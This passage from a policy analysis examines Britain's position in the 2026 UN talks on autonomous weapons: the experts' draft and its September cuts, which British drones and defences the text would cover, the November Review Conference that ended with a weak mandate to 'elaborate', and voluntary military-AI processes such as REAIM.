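The draft is more specific than the public British policy in several places, but it is no stricter about approving individual strikes. Its row on updates would partly meet the Lords committee's request that the ministry define when a new review is due. The word "significantly" in that row is also vague, but the row at least identifies the functions that matter.

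The draft says that states "should" adopt most of its measures on human control, which in a treaty would normally express an expectation, not a duty. It uses stronger wording only for the prohibitions and for some duties about responsibility, such as having effective internal procedures to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The duty to have such procedures would be useful in Britain, given the weaknesses in how the ministry responds to civilian harm.

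### What the experts cut in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after last-minute cuts. Human Rights Watch (2026) blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The cuts removed references to a weapon's design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law.

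Britain's own principles for military AI already cover ethics, reliability and understanding, so it had little domestic reason to want these cuts.

The experts also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" now clearly describes only the judgement, so a government might argue that a machine could exercise some of the control. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because other parts of the text made clear that people exercise the control.

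According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey interpreted the phrase more narrowly, saying that it created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The final text would not have required live approval of every strike even without Turkey's statement, but the statement shows how governments could accept the same sentence and still disagree about what it requires.

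A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, Britain "warmly" welcomed the report and called it a significant milestone. In its statement, which appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Britain asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus. It did not mention negotiations, a treaty or binding rules. Austria, speaking next, said that some of the changes had been fundamental and that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

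Russia, speaking just before Britain, said that humanitarian law fully applies, that people must control these weapons, and that each state should decide how. Britain has made all three points in some form, but it also wants agreed norms and technical standards, and says no state should have weapons without appropriate human involvement. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Still, if each state decides for itself what control means, the British standard gives other governments little basis for criticising Russia's.

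### Which British weapons the text would affect

The experts' definition depends on what a weapon can do. Before they adopted it, the chairman said it covered any system that could identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its main intended purpose. A Project NYX drone might therefore meet the definition if it had an autonomous mode, even if its crew normally approved every shot.

The chairman also explained how the definition treats a group of targets. If the people planning an attack choose a particular enemy formation, that counts as a specific group. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. On this reading, a missile that a pilot fires at one column of tanks may fall outside the definition even if software selects the tank, while a drone that searches a valley for any tank falls inside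 it. The rules might therefore not cover some of the missiles that Al Carns cited as a precedent, depending on how British forces use them.

The table applies the definition and the December draft's more detailed measures to the main British programmes.

| Weapon or system | Would the text cover it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One-way drone that searches for targets | Yes | Limits on targets, time, area and strikes, and a way to stop or disable it |
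| One-way drone that flies to coordinates or that a pilot steers | No | None |
| Project NYX drones and StormFighter jets | If they can choose and attack targets without a person | The same limits as for a search drone |
| Swarms from the air-launched effects programme | If they can choose and attack targets | The swarm could not significantly change its own mission |
| Phalanx and automatic defences on future ships | Probably | Little, because they fire mainly at missiles and crews can switch them off |
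| Digital Targeting Web | Not while a person approves each target, but possibly if it sends targets straight to a weapon | The legal assessment would need a person |

The requirements would mainly affect expendable search drones. They would add some cost, but a competent project team following JSP 936 might impose most of them anyway.

The draft text would let Britain buy every system in the table. It would allow drones that hunt borrowed civilian lorries and weapons that target soldiers, both of which the ICRC would forbid. Article 36 considers the lack of a ban on targeting people a serious weakness but still wanted Britain to support negotiations on the draft.

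This makes it hard to argue that the draft would cripple British forces. It also means a treaty based on the draft would satisfy only some of the demands for binding limits. The September version would satisfy fewer, because its references to reliability and predictability were removed.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva had to decide how the work should continue. In their report, the experts asked the conference to make that decision and endorse the draft elements. The previous review conference, in 2021, failed to agree on new rules after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK.

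This time the majority was larger, with 98 states supporting a binding instrument by the middle of the week, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure of 76 is a separate count of states that had endorsed negotiations on the experts' draft. The 163 states in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* voted for a resolution in New York, which did not commit them to a treaty.

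Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, diplomats had put all the proposal's main commitments in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which was the task the experts had just completed.

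On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework. The supporters of a treaty then made concessions, first accepting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions and then dropping the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about 2am on Saturday the text still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions".

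Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30am "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States are now supposed to elaborate an instrument, but they have not agreed what it will contain or whether it will be legally binding. They have to work by consensus, so any party can block the result again.

Russia and the United States both wanted a weak mandate, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept. The United States had proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

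Britain's part is less clear, because much of the drafting took place in a closed meeting. Bot Mutiny's summary lists Britain with South Korea, Japan, Turkey, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. But it also describes European and NATO states as supporting or being open to a new protocol, and France and Germany had joined the Irish-led call for a draft protocol a month earlier.

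The summary is therefore uncertain evidence about those two countries, and perhaps about Britain too. Some governments may have preferred a protocol but been willing to accept something weaker, and a short news report could easily make that look like resistance. But the description fits what Britain had already done. It had joined neither call to negotiate and had asked for a mandate with broad support, which in a consensus body means one that Russia can accept.

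There is no evidence that Britain caused the outcome. Russia would have rejected the word "negotiate" even if Britain had supported it. British support might have further isolated the United States but could not have overcome a veto.

### Whether a treaty would work

The government's best practical argument is that the states most likely to misuse these weapons would ignore a treaty or refuse to join it. For example, a new treaty would probably not have stopped Russia from sending a drone to attack the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

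Checking compliance would also be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but an autonomous mode may be a few lines of code that an army can add after the inspection. Governments are unlikely to show their targeting software to rivals. Investigators would often have to rely on wreckage, as Ukraine did, and may not be able to tell from it which mode the operator had selected.

Both problems also affect the law Britain already relies on. Russia can break the existing rule on protecting civilians, and investigators struggle to establish what a commander knew before an attack, but Britain does not conclude that the rule is worthless. A treaty requiring a time limit on every search drone might be easier to enforce in one respect, because investigators could sometimes recover the setting from the drone's computer.

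The government's insistence that the main military powers take part is also hard to reconcile with its record on other weapons. In its 2025 working paper, Britain promised to keep urging states to join the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia, China and the United States belong to neither treaty, but Britain evidently thought both were worth having without them. States negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and Gordon Brown's government accepted the cluster munitions ban in 2008, although it had earlier wanted to keep some of Britain's cluster munitions.

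Autonomous weapons may be a harder case than mines, because Britain expects them to be central to a war with Russia. An army can slow an advance without mines, but if it gave up every weapon that can attack without a radio link, it could lose many of its drones to jamming. That is a good reason to reject a total ban, but the experts' draft would still allow a drone to attack tanks after losing contact.

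A treaty's main value to Britain might be as a constraint on its own government. Ministers can change a policy quickly, and a government under pressure in a war might want to. Leaving a CCW protocol takes a year, and a state that is in an armed conflict when the year ends remains bound until the conflict is over. A minimum standard set by treaty would therefore be hardest to abandon when commanders had the strongest reasons to do so, which supporters of looser rules might see as the treaty's greatest danger.

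A treaty would also give Britain and other states a basis for questioning each other. If a protocol required limits on time and area, allies could ask what limits a British drone had, and ministers would find parliamentary questions harder to deflect.

A binding treaty could be too vague to impose much on its members. If negotiators kept the phrase "context-appropriate" and said only that states "should" limit their weapons, Britain could sign and carry on much as before. Whether the agreement is legally binding, the question that divided the conference, matters less than it seems unless the text also contains definite duties. A non-binding agreement with clear limits might change behaviour more than a vague treaty, although governments could abandon it more easily.

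States can update shared good practice as the technology changes, and it might attract the United States, which would not accept a binding text. It can include the examples that Britain's policy lacks, such as how long a drone may search farmland with villages in it. Transformer's article criticises the assumption that states must choose between a binding treaty and nothing. A treaty could contain a few lasting limits, with more detailed guidance alongside it.

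Britain has a stronger case for supporting negotiations than for promising to sign whatever emerges. It already accepts the draft's main prohibitions and says it will always keep meaningful control. It would keep its veto within the CCW, and could argue there for an exception for missile defence or for clearer technical standards. The ICRC's stricter limits would require Britain to give up more, especially the rule that civilians must be absent, and ministers could reasonably want to see the military evidence before accepting them.

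### Military AI outside the weapons talks

Britain is more willing to lead on voluntary measures. It co-sponsored a separate UN resolution on AI in the military domain and contributed to the secretary-general's report that followed, as the Foreign Office told Parliament in October 2026. It also co-sponsors the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) process, which the Netherlands started.

REAIM held summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya will host the next in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security (2026). The process is open to companies and researchers as well as governments, and it covers military AI in general. Participants can therefore discuss targeting software of the kind Britain wants for the Digital Targeting Web, most of which falls outside the CCW definition.

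An expert commission set up to inform REAIM reported in September 2025. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, it recommended that states keep people responsible for military AI throughout its life and ensure that AI can never authorise a nuclear strike. It also called for a permanent dialogue between governments and a network of specialists to help countries with less expertise. The nuclear recommendation is close to the narrower ban that the British government did not offer the Lords committee.

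The article from CIGI, a Canadian think tank, argues that such advice is unlikely to have much influence while the United States aims to dominate autonomous weapons and its defence department pushes to adopt AI faster. REAIM also cannot make anyone follow its recommendations, and the Netherlands did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. So Britain supports one process without Russia while arguing that another must include it. The government could reply that voluntary practice among allies is useful without Russia but binding limits are not, though its support for the landmine and cluster munitions treaties weakens this argument.

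The talks on autonomous weapons and those on military AI more broadly would work better together. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect them. A rule for drones alone would not cover mistakes in the software that finds their targets. Britain takes part in both sets of talks and is building both kinds of system, so it could share useful experience if it is willing to describe how its own checks work.

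Britain may next have to decide whether to join negotiations outside the CCW. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to pursue rules there, as campaigners had already suggested after the failure in 2021. If Austria, Mexico and others start such negotiations, Britain could join and try to protect its missile defences and drones from an unworkable ban. If it stays away, it will remain free to decide what human involvement means, but other states will write the rules without it.
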